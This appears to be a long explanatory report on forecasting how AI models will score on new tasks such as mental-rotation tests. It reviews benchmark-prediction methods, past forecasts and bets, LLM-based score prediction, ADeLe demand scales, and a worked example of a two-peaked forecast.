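Hiding random cells is an easy test, since the remaining cells usually include scores from models about as strong as the target. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) ran a harder test of methods that estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few questions. The researchers fitted the methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%. All but one of the structured methods did worse than scoring a random sample of questions, and the exception, AIPW, wasn't clearly better.

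Once all strong models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, their scores can't distinguish between them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined whether the transcripts, the records of how the models solved each item, still could.

The study grouped models by half-year of release and used seven or eight models from one period as references for eight from the next. An item counted as easy if the three best reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to easy items and had to predict each new model's ability on the harder ones. The tests covered science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity.

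In pairwise judging, the most successful method, a language model judges which of two transcripts shows greater capability. The table gives mean squared errors on an ability scale for the 16 models in the main test.

| Method | Error | Does the error grow as models pass the reference range? |
|---|---|---|
| Give every model the references' average ability | 1.37 | Yes |
| Convert each transcript into a list of numbers | 1.01 | Yes |
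| Have a judge grade one transcript at a time | 1.01 | Yes |
| Measure features such as length and style | 0.86 | Yes |
| Have a judge compare two transcripts | 0.26 | No |

A squared error of 0.26 means the predictions typically missed by about 0.5 units, compared with 1.2 for the simple average. The improvement was statistically clear only in programming and cybersecurity. Pairwise judging also beat the average for all six closed models tested on programming, although their hidden reasoning wasn't available.

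However, pairwise judging failed badly when the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025. In mathematics, its error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2 to 3 units. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts cut the error to 3.37, but this drop could be due to chance. So the method stayed accurate for models stronger than the references, but not for models that solved problems in a new way.

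The study doesn't include any tests of vision. Scores on rotation tests are also often too low to separate models, rather than too high, and some correct answers are lucky guesses. A transcript of a lucky guess may show poor reasoning, but the study provides no data on how such transcripts relate to later success.

### What these methods assume about a new rotation test

Every method that uses other benchmarks depends on the new test resembling tasks already in the table. The BenchPress formula requires an average $\bar{x}_b$ and numbers $v_b$ for each test, and a test that no model has taken has neither. A forecaster could substitute the values of a typical benchmark, but GPT-6 Astra's low score on RoTA-Bench shows that the resulting forecast can be far too high.

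Running a few older models on the test would give a rough estimate of its difficulty and show which benchmarks it resembles. BenchPress's table includes only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, so even the least-tested benchmark in it has far more data than a new task. Eight scores on a new task would also have to differ by more than chance, because a prediction program would treat even random differences between guessing models as information.

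The methods also assume that new models resemble old ones, which failed to hold when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trend lines on four measures of progress. Three were best described by separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Extending the old line would have given predictions that were too low by a growing amount.

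The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because developers hadn't trained models for its unusual restrictions. Epoch AI points out that the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. A program can also generate and mark rotation puzzles, so developers could train models on them in the same way, and a table of past scores wouldn't show that they had started.

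## How well do people and models predict which new tasks a model will solve?

Methods that predict from a table of scores have little data to use when a rotation test is new. But a person or another language model can still read the puzzles and judge whether a model will solve them. Both have made such forecasts before, but much of that record concerns models that are now old, so it is more useful for learning how forecasters go wrong than for learning what current models can do.

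### Letter grids that GPT-4 couldn't fill

Around the end of 2023, AI researchers Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano disagreed about how long some simple puzzles would stay hard for language models. Their exchange is in the comments on Taylor's *2023 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Taylor had asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions. Taylor thought that by July 2025 a model might solve that exact prompt but would probably still fail "something nearby that's easy for humans".

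They moved on to grids, which the solver fills with letters so that the rows and columns obey given rules. Taylor kept several of these puzzles offline so that no model could train on them. In an early test, GPT-4 solved one of three. It failed another grid after describing the four corners as distinct, although three of them were A.

Christiano proposed a puzzle with a 4 by 4 grid of letters. One row and one column each repeat a single letter four times, a second column has the same letter three times, and no other row or column repeats a letter. He gave a 70% chance that an agent built on a language model could solve it by the end of 2024. Taylor thought the best model would probably solve fewer than four of eight puzzles, which were Christiano's and seven held-out ones.

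Taylor later gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1 eight grid puzzles, reworded to use coloured stones, and it solved seven. It failed on a puzzle whose wording Taylor had to clarify partway through. Taylor conceded that Christiano had expected this result. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the word-sequence forecast false too, having underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

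Christiano was right about this kind of puzzle, but his own grid wasn't among the eight, so nobody can strictly score the 70%.

He also made a bolder forecast, which he called a wild guess. He gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2024 Taylor would be unable, with about an hour of tinkering, to design a similar task that was easy for people but hard for the best public agent. "Easy" meant that at least 5% of college graduates could do it within five minutes. Of these examples, this forecast is the closest to predicting results on a truly new test, because it covered tasks nobody had yet designed and models nobody had yet released. There is no recorded outcome, because settling the forecast would have required someone to spend about an hour trying to design such a task.

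### A three-year bet on pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet in June 2022 about image generators. Generators then could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Combining parts as instructed is called compositionality. A reader, Vitor, argued that these systems failed at it because they had no internal model of the world, and that fully fixing the problem might take human-level AI.

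In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander reasoned mostly by extrapolation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published lists of prompts that GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 got wrong. Alexander ran them on a newer version of GPT-3, which got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right and about four and a half of the six GPT-3 failures. He concluded that the failures people pointed to usually disappeared within a year or two. That evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the lists contained only failures, and a model whose answers vary will get some of its old failures right on a second try even if it hasn't improved.

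The two men agreed on five prompts, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on June 1, 2025, the best available model got every detail right in at least one image for three of the five prompts. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) describes the interim checks.

| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
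| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; the agreed referee, Gwern, confirmed the win |

Alexander won, but he had originally expected such problems to go away within a few months. He also declared victory in September 2022 after counting three passes, while Surge's graders counted only one.

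Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would satisfy Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, by the end of 2023. The community forecast from 85 people was 90%, and the prediction markets that Astral Codex Ten cites gave 62%. The best generator fell one prompt short of winning the bet. The forecasts' Brier scores were 0.81 and 0.38, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have received.

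The best-of-ten rule made the bet easier to win than it sounds. If a generator gets everything right in a share $r$ of its images, its chance of passing a prompt is

$$1 - (1-r)^{10}$$

If $r$ is only 7%, the chance is 52%. The generator would then win the bet slightly more than half the time if all five prompts were equally hard. GPT-4o did much better, since all its winning pictures came on the first try.

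People still disagree about what Alexander proved by winning the bet. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander met the terms but disputes that AI has mastered compositionality. GPT-4o also failed a longer prompt from Alexander for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key. The bet's few fixed prompts made it easy to settle but were too small a sample to show whether AI has mastered compositionality.

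### Carlini's forecasting game

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game that tested how well many people could predict GPT-4's performance on 28 questions. For each question, players stated the probability that the launch version of GPT-4 would answer correctly. The tasks included naming the capital of France, integrating by parts, playing Wordle and finding the best move in chess.

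The game scored each answer by applying the loss that developers use to train language models to the probability the player gave the actual outcome. Answering 50% every time guarantees a loss of 0.69. According to Carlini's results page, players' average loss was lower than that on only two of the 28 questions, the capital and the integral. The mean of the 28 averages is 1.40, about the loss a player would get by giving the correct outcome 25% every time.

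Players were badly overconfident as a group, because well-calibrated forecasts can't have an average log loss worse than 0.69 in the long run. A minority of players may account for much of the loss, though, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 1% to what happens gets a log loss of 4.6. The averages also don't show whether players overestimated or underestimated GPT-4.

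Three of the four worst-predicted questions have names that suggest arranging things in space: "ASCII hello", "Tic-tac-toe best move" and "Drawing hello". Their average losses were all above 2.1. But players did comparatively well on drawing the US flag and on a whole game of tic-tac-toe, with losses of 0.73 and 0.83. The six questions whose names suggest drawings or boards have an average loss of 1.62, compared with 1.34 for the other 22. This weakly suggests that people find spatial tasks harder to predict.

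### Surveys of benchmark scores

In surveys, forecasters have also predicted how new models would score on established benchmarks, so they had earlier scores to work from.

The early forecasts were much too low. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes a contest on two text benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, in which the first year's actual scores fell in the far upper tail of the predictions. In a 2022 tournament, experts gave probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models went on to reach on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions, gave just 9%, 7% and 20%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

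The same general progress raised all three scores, so the results weren't independent, and the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than three separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 740 chance of all three happening.

Some forecasters improved quickly. In the second year of the MATH and MMLU contest, the forecasting site Metaculus and the post's author were both well calibrated. But Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, found that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in a separate tournament on AI progress, which mostly covered the period before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

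#### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, a more recent survey asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Participants could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions with the outcomes. The starting scores in the table include those from OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was open.

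| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

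For the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. On average, the intervals contained the outcome 81% of the time, which is almost exactly the intended rate, but five outcomes are too few to show that the intervals were well calibrated. The OSWorld coverage may also be out of date, because Epoch AI first recorded the outcome as 66.3%.

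Forecasters' reasons help explain their errors. On Cybench, some said the tasks looked hard but didn't extrapolate from existing scores, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores in hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, they reasonably expected companies to keep training for a popular benchmark, but this led to a forecast 7 points too high. On FrontierMath, forecasts were too low before o3 and somewhat too high afterwards, so people overreacted slightly to a single large jump.

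Other forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmark scores. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the quantitative measures in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

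The same group helped run another survey, introduced in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Its questions cover progress through the end of the year, so final results aren't available yet.

### Predicting a score from a written description

Language models can also predict a model's score on a test from a description of the test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 and other models descriptions of tests and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score on each, from 0 to 100. The predictions were therefore for known models on new tasks. They collected 2,290 results from research papers. A typical description covered the task, the source of the data, the prompt, the marking method and any signs of difficulty, such as the number of options.

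The forecasting model may already have read the answer, a problem called leakage. To guard against this, Park and colleagues removed the datasets' names and all numerical results from the descriptions. They checked 60 descriptions by hand and found one that still identified its dataset, but none that revealed the score. They also separated out 1,523 results from 2025, after GPT-5's training data ended.

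Letting the forecaster search the web created another leak. GPT-5's built-in search made about 70% of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so Park and colleagues replaced it with a search tool that blocked those papers.

Finally, they ran a live test in which GPT-5 predicted 79 results from 52 newly released papers before outside search engines had indexed the papers. The table shows the average error in points.

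| Forecaster | 2023–2024 results | 2025 results | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average score, every time | 21.4 | 23.0 | 25.5 |
| The scores of tests with similar descriptions | 19.9 | 21.2 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 19.6 | 19.6 | – |
| GPT-5 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5 with search | – | – | 14.1 |

GPT-5's error hardly changed for results from after its training cutoff, which suggests that its predictions weren't just memorized results. Its predictions for 2025 correlated at 0.62 with the actual scores, so they accounted for a little under 40% of the variation. On the 30-question Purdue test, an error of 14.8 percentage points would be between four and five questions.

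In a small trial, people predicted less accurately than GPT-5 did on the same items. Seven doctoral students in language processing and machine learning each made 20 predictions from the same descriptions. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the average score every time.

GPT-5 ranked tests better than it predicted scores. When two results differed only in which part of a dataset they covered, it picked the higher one much more often than chance, especially when the gap was large. A researcher with two versions of a rotation test could therefore get a useful answer by asking a model which version is harder, even if its predicted scores are unreliable.

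Park and colleagues also studied the 100 largest errors in predicted accuracy. In 34%, the forecaster stayed too close to the score expected from guessing. In 32%, it underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps, and in 22% it assumed that a model's general ability would carry over to the task. All three errors could easily occur in forecasts for a rotation test. A forecaster might predict 20% on the Purdue test because each question has five options, or 80% because the model is excellent at mathematics.

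The researchers rewrote 50 descriptions with between 2 and 20 answer options to test whether the predictions respond to the chance level. More options lowered the prediction in every case, by an average of 15.6 points. Going from 2 to 20 options lowers chance accuracy by 45 points, from 50% to 5%. The right drop for a given task is between zero, for a model that always answers correctly, and 45 points, for one that always picks at random. The experiment didn't measure actual scores, so it can't show whether 15.6 points was about right.

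A forecast for an upcoming model would probably be less accurate than these. All of these forecasts were about GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two older models, and GPT-5's training data could have included a great deal about them. The descriptions also came from finished papers, which tend to be more specific than a proposal for a test that doesn't exist yet.

### Asking a model about itself

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can predict which tasks they will do well on. The tasks used tables of data about people, finance, medicine and transport. In each task, a model read a row of facts and gave the probability of an outcome, such as a patient having diabetes. The researchers measured success with the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random case where the outcome happened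 than to a random one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Before each task, the model read the task's description, predicted its own AUC, and rated its confidence on two scales, 1 to 5 and 0 to 1. GPT-4o's answers correlated somewhat with its actual performance across 31 datasets. The answers from the smaller models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) were essentially useless for predicting their performance.

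Running the model on the task without an answer key gave a better signal. Ren and colleagues measured how widely each model's probabilities varied from row to row. This spread accounted for 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUC and 27% of the variation in Llama's (correlations of about 0.78 and 0.52). A model that gives nearly the same probability for every row probably can't tell the cases apart.

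A tester could try something similar on a rotation test by checking whether a model always spreads its probability evenly over the options, which would be a warning sign. This check would miss a model that confidently picks the mirror image every time, because its probabilities would vary widely even though its answers were wrong.

Success on one task was also a weak guide to success on another task from the same data. When GPT-4o-mini predicted different columns of the same tables, only 19% of the variation in its AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset. Much of the variation within datasets arose because some columns were harder for any method to predict. After the researchers adjusted for this using a conventional program trained on the data, the share between datasets rose to 53%. So GPT-4o-mini did do better on some datasets than others, but knowing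 which ones wasn't enough to predict its score on a particular task.

Another language model's results were more informative than the conventional program's. The AUCs of GPT-4o-mini and Llama correlated at about 0.7 across tasks, more strongly than either did with the conventional program. Some tasks were evidently hard for language models in particular, which is another reason to try an older model on a new rotation test first.

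### Too pessimistic or too optimistic?

The biggest pessimistic errors came from people, such as Taylor and Vitor, who saw a model fail and expected the failure to last for years. The 2022 superforecasters also expected too little progress. Optimists more often got the timing wrong, expecting image generators to follow instructions within a year and SWE-bench Verified scores to reach the high eighties by the end of 2025. Someone who sees a current model fail a rotation test can therefore be fairly confident that it will fail a similar one next week, but much less confident about a model released two years later.

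This pattern rests on a handful of cases, and some are famous because somebody lost a bet that a task would stay hard. Winning bets of this kind get less attention, so the known cases may overrepresent the losing ones.

None of these records includes a forecast about mental rotation. The letter grids have a layout, but a model can handle them entirely as text. Ren and colleagues used only tables. Park and colleagues illustrate their method with ConceptARC, a set of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, but they don't report separate errors for visual or spatial tasks. The image bet depended on where things were in a picture, but it tested drawing rather than judging rotation.

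OSWorld is the closest case to rotation puzzles in the 2025 survey, since its tasks involve software that people operate by looking at a screen. The more cautious forecasters thought models would struggle because they were weak at handling images. Epoch AI considers that argument overstated, because a model can do much of the benchmark without using the graphical interface. Even if models were weak at handling images, the forecasters may have been wrong to assume the test required that skill. Someone who predicts a low rotation score for the same reason could make the same mistake if the puzzle can be solved from coordinates or with code.

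GPT-5's average miss of 15 points is the best available starting estimate of the error in forecasting a rotation score from a description. The error is probably larger for a new model, and individual misses can be larger than the average. GPT-5.6's Purdue scores varied so widely with the prompt and the axes that no single prediction from a description omitting those details could have been close to all of them.

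## What must a forecast for a new task contain?

A forecaster who can test the model doesn't have to rely only on a written description of the task. They can work out which skills the new task requires, test the model on each one, and use the results to assign a probability to every possible score. The procedure has six steps, each of which guards against a mistake that forecasters or testers can easily make.

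1. Fix the task, the model, the elicitation (everything the tester chooses in order to draw out the model's ability) and the date. GPT-5.6's scores on the Revised Purdue test show how much the elicitation can matter. The date shows which results the forecaster could have seen.
2. List the demands that the task makes on a solver. Calling a test "spatial" isn't enough, since some models that could recognise a car from any angle scored at chance on mental rotation.
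3. Measure the model on a small test of each demand. A large benchmark mixes many skills, so its overall score can hide a serious weakness in one of them.
4. List the routes by which the model could succeed. A test may not require the skill it seems to, as with OSWorld and its graphical interface.
5. State a distribution. A single number doesn't show whether the forecaster expects a middling score or thinks the score will be either very high or very low.
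6. Score the forecast on fresh items. If the answers are already online, a high score may reflect memory or a web search.

### Rating a task with ADeLe

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is the best-developed way to list a task's demands and measure a model against them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used it to rate 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). Eleven scales cover general skills, such as attention, logical reasoning and spatio-physical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate number gives the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% with four options.

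Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and a written guide describes every level with examples. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to answer a question at level $l$, or one in 100 at level 3. GPT-4o reads the guide and the question, reasons step by step and gives a rating. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three of them rating each question, and settled their larger differences by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

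The scales can separate demands that a topic label would lump together. One question in the guide asks for the smallest number of pieces that result from cutting a 2019-sided polygon along certain diagonals. It is an example of level 5+ for logical reasoning but only level 1 for spatio-physical reasoning, even though it sounds like a spatial problem. Under the guide's instructions, raters count only the spatial reasoning that a solver can't avoid.

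#### From ratings to abilities

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Otherwise, a model with enough chemistry knowledge might fail a chemistry question because the logic is too difficult. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve, like the one used for Epoch AI's general index. The model's ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right.

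For Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of the natural sciences, 3,785 questions remained and the estimated ability was 4.3. The model got 62% of those questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40%, but the ability estimate would stay at 4.3. A forecaster can therefore apply the estimate to a test with a different mix of easy and hard questions. Unlike Epoch AI's general index, the estimate also stays the same when other models are added to the comparison.

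The simplest way to predict a result is to compare the model's ability profile with the question's demand profile. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2.

#### How well the ratings predict success

To make more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each of 15 models, using the ratings of past questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. They compared these programs with two that used the text of the questions. One was a fine-tuned language model, and the other used averaged word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the words' meanings).

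The table gives the AUC, which measures how well a program separates the questions a model got right from those it got wrong (0.5 is no better than guessing). The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
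| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings were no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they lost less accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Once GPT-4o had produced the ratings, training the program took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the fine-tuned model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

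A new rotation test is most like the benchmarks in the bottom row. The AUC in that row was only 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Zhou and colleagues think the AUC dropped mainly because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and include very few questions hard enough for the strongest models.

The AUC measures how well the program ranks questions, while a forecaster usually wants to know the total score. On the left-out benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points. But that figure combines many benchmarks, and predictions that are too high for one may offset predictions that are too low for another, so the error for a single new test could be much larger.

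### What the scales miss about rotation

ADeLe has no scale for vision. Zhou and colleagues' initial list of abilities included visual processing, but they dropped that ability because they were testing models on text. A demand profile therefore doesn't measure how hard it is to read depth from a drawing, although misread pictures caused 42 of the 44 wrong answers examined in BedBench.

The spatio-physical scale covers part of what a rotation puzzle requires. Level 1 involves matching a shape to a template without turning it, and level 2 adds simple manipulations of one or two objects. Level 3 requires a mental model of a three-dimensional scene or several steps in two dimensions. Level 4 involves complex transformations, such as predicting how shadows change as a light moves around an object. A Shepard and Metzler pair would probably rate 3 or 4 if the solver has to imagine the turn. It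 could rate much lower if the solver can work from coordinates, because the guide counts only unavoidable spatial reasoning. Most of the demand would then move to the scales for logic and quantities.

The rule of thumb about people gives yet another answer, level 1, because people got 91% of PureSpace's hard rotation items right and the rule puts questions that nearly everyone can answer at that level. The rule works only if tasks are about as hard for other solvers as they are for people, and rotation is one of the clearest exceptions.

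The battery also contains few questions that mainly test this skill. According to a chart in a 2026 post by the ADeLe Team, the spatio-physical ability estimates rest on 618 questions, about 4% of the total.

#### Later work

Researchers have extended the method in several directions, but none of this work supplies a tested scale for rotating objects in pictures.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions ADeLe*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, followed the profiles of 21 models over time. At least one model had passed level 5 in every group of scales. Since no question is rated above 5, the estimates for the strongest models now depend on extrapolation. The post also warns that one ability can replace another. For example, a model that already knows the distance between two villages can answer a question about it without the documents and geometry the question seems to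 require. Similarly, a model could solve a rotation puzzle by calculating with coordinates instead of visualizing the rotation.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to tie the levels to the success rates of the world's population. They took results from school and cognitive tests and had a language model estimate how everyone else would have done. They left out all questions that need a picture. In its post, the Policy Lab considers the extrapolation too fragile to rely on.

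*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful follow-up on spatial ability. The researchers wrote guides for 18 capabilities, including a group for understanding objects and space, and profiled six AI systems. They then asked 410 employees how important each capability was for their work. An importance rating doesn't measure how much of a capability the work requires, so the method can't show whether a system is good enough. Prunty and colleagues compare it to shortlisting job candidates, who must still pass a trial period.

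Missing measurements can also distort a profile. *RouteAlign* (2026) matches incoming tasks to the models most likely to do them well. If a model has no results for a capability, that capability adds nothing to the model's estimate, as if the model lacked it. That may be a sensible precaution when choosing a model for a job, but a forecaster should treat the capability as unknown and widen the forecast's range.

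For now, a forecaster has to write the visual scales for a rotation test. These could start with hidden parts and the type of configuration, which accounted for about half of the variation in difficulty for people on the Vandenberg and Kuse test. For models, the scales should probably also cover how closely the wrong options resemble the right one and whether the drawings show the axes.

### An invented test and its parts

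Suppose a researcher designs a rotation test with 40 items. Each item shows a new figure made of ten cubes, with four drawings below it. One drawing shows the same figure rotated in depth, and the others show its mirror image or a figure with one cube moved. The model gets one attempt at each item, with a fixed prompt and no tools. Guessing would score 25%.

The forecaster lists three ways a model could get a high score. It could turn each drawing into coordinates and compare those, compare the figures by sight, or find the right option from some clue in the options themselves. The results so far make comparison by sight look unlikely, and careful puzzle design can remove the clues, which leaves coordinates as the remaining method.

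Two small tests would measure how well the model performs each step of that route. In one, the model writes down the coordinates of the cubes in ten drawings. In the other, it receives correct coordinates as text and says which figures match.

The parts also have to work together. *DISSECT* (2026) uses a two-pass test in which the model first describes a picture without answering the question, then answers from its own description without seeing the picture. On the rotation test, a high score in the second pass would show that the coordinates route works from start to finish.

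Good scores on the separate parts of a task can be misleading, because a model may still fail the whole task. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) splits geometry problems into questions about what the diagram shows and versions of the problem in which a full description replaces the diagram. It has a separate category for problems that a model fails despite passing both parts.

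Reading errors also add up over the five drawings in each item. A model that reads 90% of drawings correctly would read all five correctly in 59% of items.

### A forecast with two peaks

After these small tests, suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the model can turn the pictures into reliable coordinates. If it can, it should get 95% of the items right. If it can't, it will be guessing and should get 25%. The average is

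$$0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 25\% = 60\%$$

That is 24 right answers on the 40 items. But the model is expected to get about 38 right in one case and 10 in the other, so a forecast of 24 will be off by about 14 items, or 35 percentage points, either way. The chance that the score falls anywhere from 17 to 33 is less than 1%.

The forecast should therefore have two peaks, one around 10 and one around 38, with half of the probability under each. A single peak around 24 would get a worse (higher) Brier score. For example, a bell curve centred on 24 with a standard deviation of 4 gives an 87% probability of at least 20 right answers and an 8% probability of at least 30. Its average Brier score over these two thresholds would be 0.43 if the model scored 38 and 0.38 if it scored 10. The two-peaked forecast gives both thresholds 50% and scores 0.25 in either case.

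A score of 0.25 is no better than saying 50% to everything, but that is reasonable at these thresholds because the forecaster doesn't know what will happen. The two-peaked forecast does better at other thresholds because it gives almost no probability to scores in the middle, while the single hump puts nearly all of its probability there.

#### What ten trial items would show

Running the model on ten extra items, made in the same way as the other 40, would usually settle the matter. A right answer is $0.95/0.25 = 3.8$ times as likely if the model can produce the coordinates, and a wrong answer is $0.75/0.05 = 15$ times as likely if it can't. Starting from even odds, the odds that it can after $k$ right answers out of ten are

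$$\frac{3.8^k}{15^{10-k}}$$

The odds are 193 to 1 in favor with eight right, about 3.4 to 1 in favor with seven, and about 17 to 1 against with six.

One answer can change the odds by a suspicious amount because the forecaster assumed that the model either has the skill or lacks it completely. A model that reads most drawings correctly might score somewhere in between. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the model has partial skill and gets 60% of items right, and a 40% chance to each of the original cases. The average is still 60%, but the forecaster would now draw quite different conclusions from the trial.

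| Right answers out of 10 | Full skill, if only two cases are possible | Full skill, with three cases | Partial skill, with three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 94% | 6% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 55% | 45% |
| 7 | 77% | 9% | 89% |
| 6 | 6% | 1% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 63% |

If a model gets eight of ten items right, a forecaster who allowed for only two cases would be almost certain of a score near 95%. A forecaster who included a third case would consider 95% and 60% about equally likely. Ten items are enough to distinguish a skilled model from one that is guessing, but often too few to distinguish a very good model from a moderately good one.

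The calculation also assumes that the trial items are as hard as the real ones and that the model's errors are independent. The tester should draw both sets at random from the same pool and keep the trial items out of the final score.

For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster can run the trial only on an older model. If the older model succeeds, its successor probably will too. A failure is weaker evidence that the successor will fail, since a little extra training can raise a score sharply, as it did on BedBench.

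### Fresh items and dated forecasts

Generating test items with a program, as in SpatialViz-Bench, is the easiest way to protect against leaked answers. People still have to check that they can read the drawings, which was a problem even for the carefully revised Purdue test. The test will also be narrow if the program varies only one kind of figure, such as cubes. A developer who obtains the program can generate unlimited practice material, so the tester should keep it private until scoring is over.

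The items in a private test set, such as the redrawn Vandenberg and Kuse test, are secret, so outsiders can't inspect them or repeat the results. A single public copy can end that secrecy, as the Purdue test's appearance on Hugging Face shows. Testing a closed model also usually means sending the pictures to its developer's computers, so the items are no longer entirely private after the first run.

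Registering a forecast means publishing it, or giving it to someone trustworthy, before the model comes out. The survey of forecasts for 2025 is an example. Apart from the time it took participants, its main drawback was the year-long wait. Events can also make the questions outdated, as OpenAI's announcement of o3 did.

Someone also has to run the test, or the forecast may remain unsettled, like Christiano's forecast about the tasks Taylor might design. A registered forecast should therefore include the name of the person who will run the test and a rule for what happens if the company releases the model late or withdraws it.

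### Why not just run the test?

If the test exists and the model is available, running the test is nearly always better than forecasting the score. GPT-6 Astra typically took about three minutes per photograph on the furniture test, and at that speed a 40-item test would take two hours. Building a model's profile with the full ADeLe battery means asking it 16,108 questions, about 400 times as many. The profile can be reused for later tests, but for a single small test, building it is much more work than running the test, and the forecast is still uncertain.

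Researchers who work on prediction mostly accept this. Park and colleagues say their forecasts don't replace running a benchmark, and compare them to the computer screening that helps chemists choose which molecules to test in the laboratory. Prunty and colleagues likewise expect organisations to try a system out before relying on it. Using the ten trial items improves the forecast, but it means running part of the test.

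*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* points out that new tasks take so much time and money to write and check that it is hard to build benchmarks fast enough to keep up with the models. A researcher with ideas for five rotation tests may have the time and money to build only one, and a rough forecast can help pick one that is neither too easy nor too hard. GPT-5's predictions were nearly as accurate for newly introduced datasets (an average error of 15.1 points) as for established ones (14.7 points).

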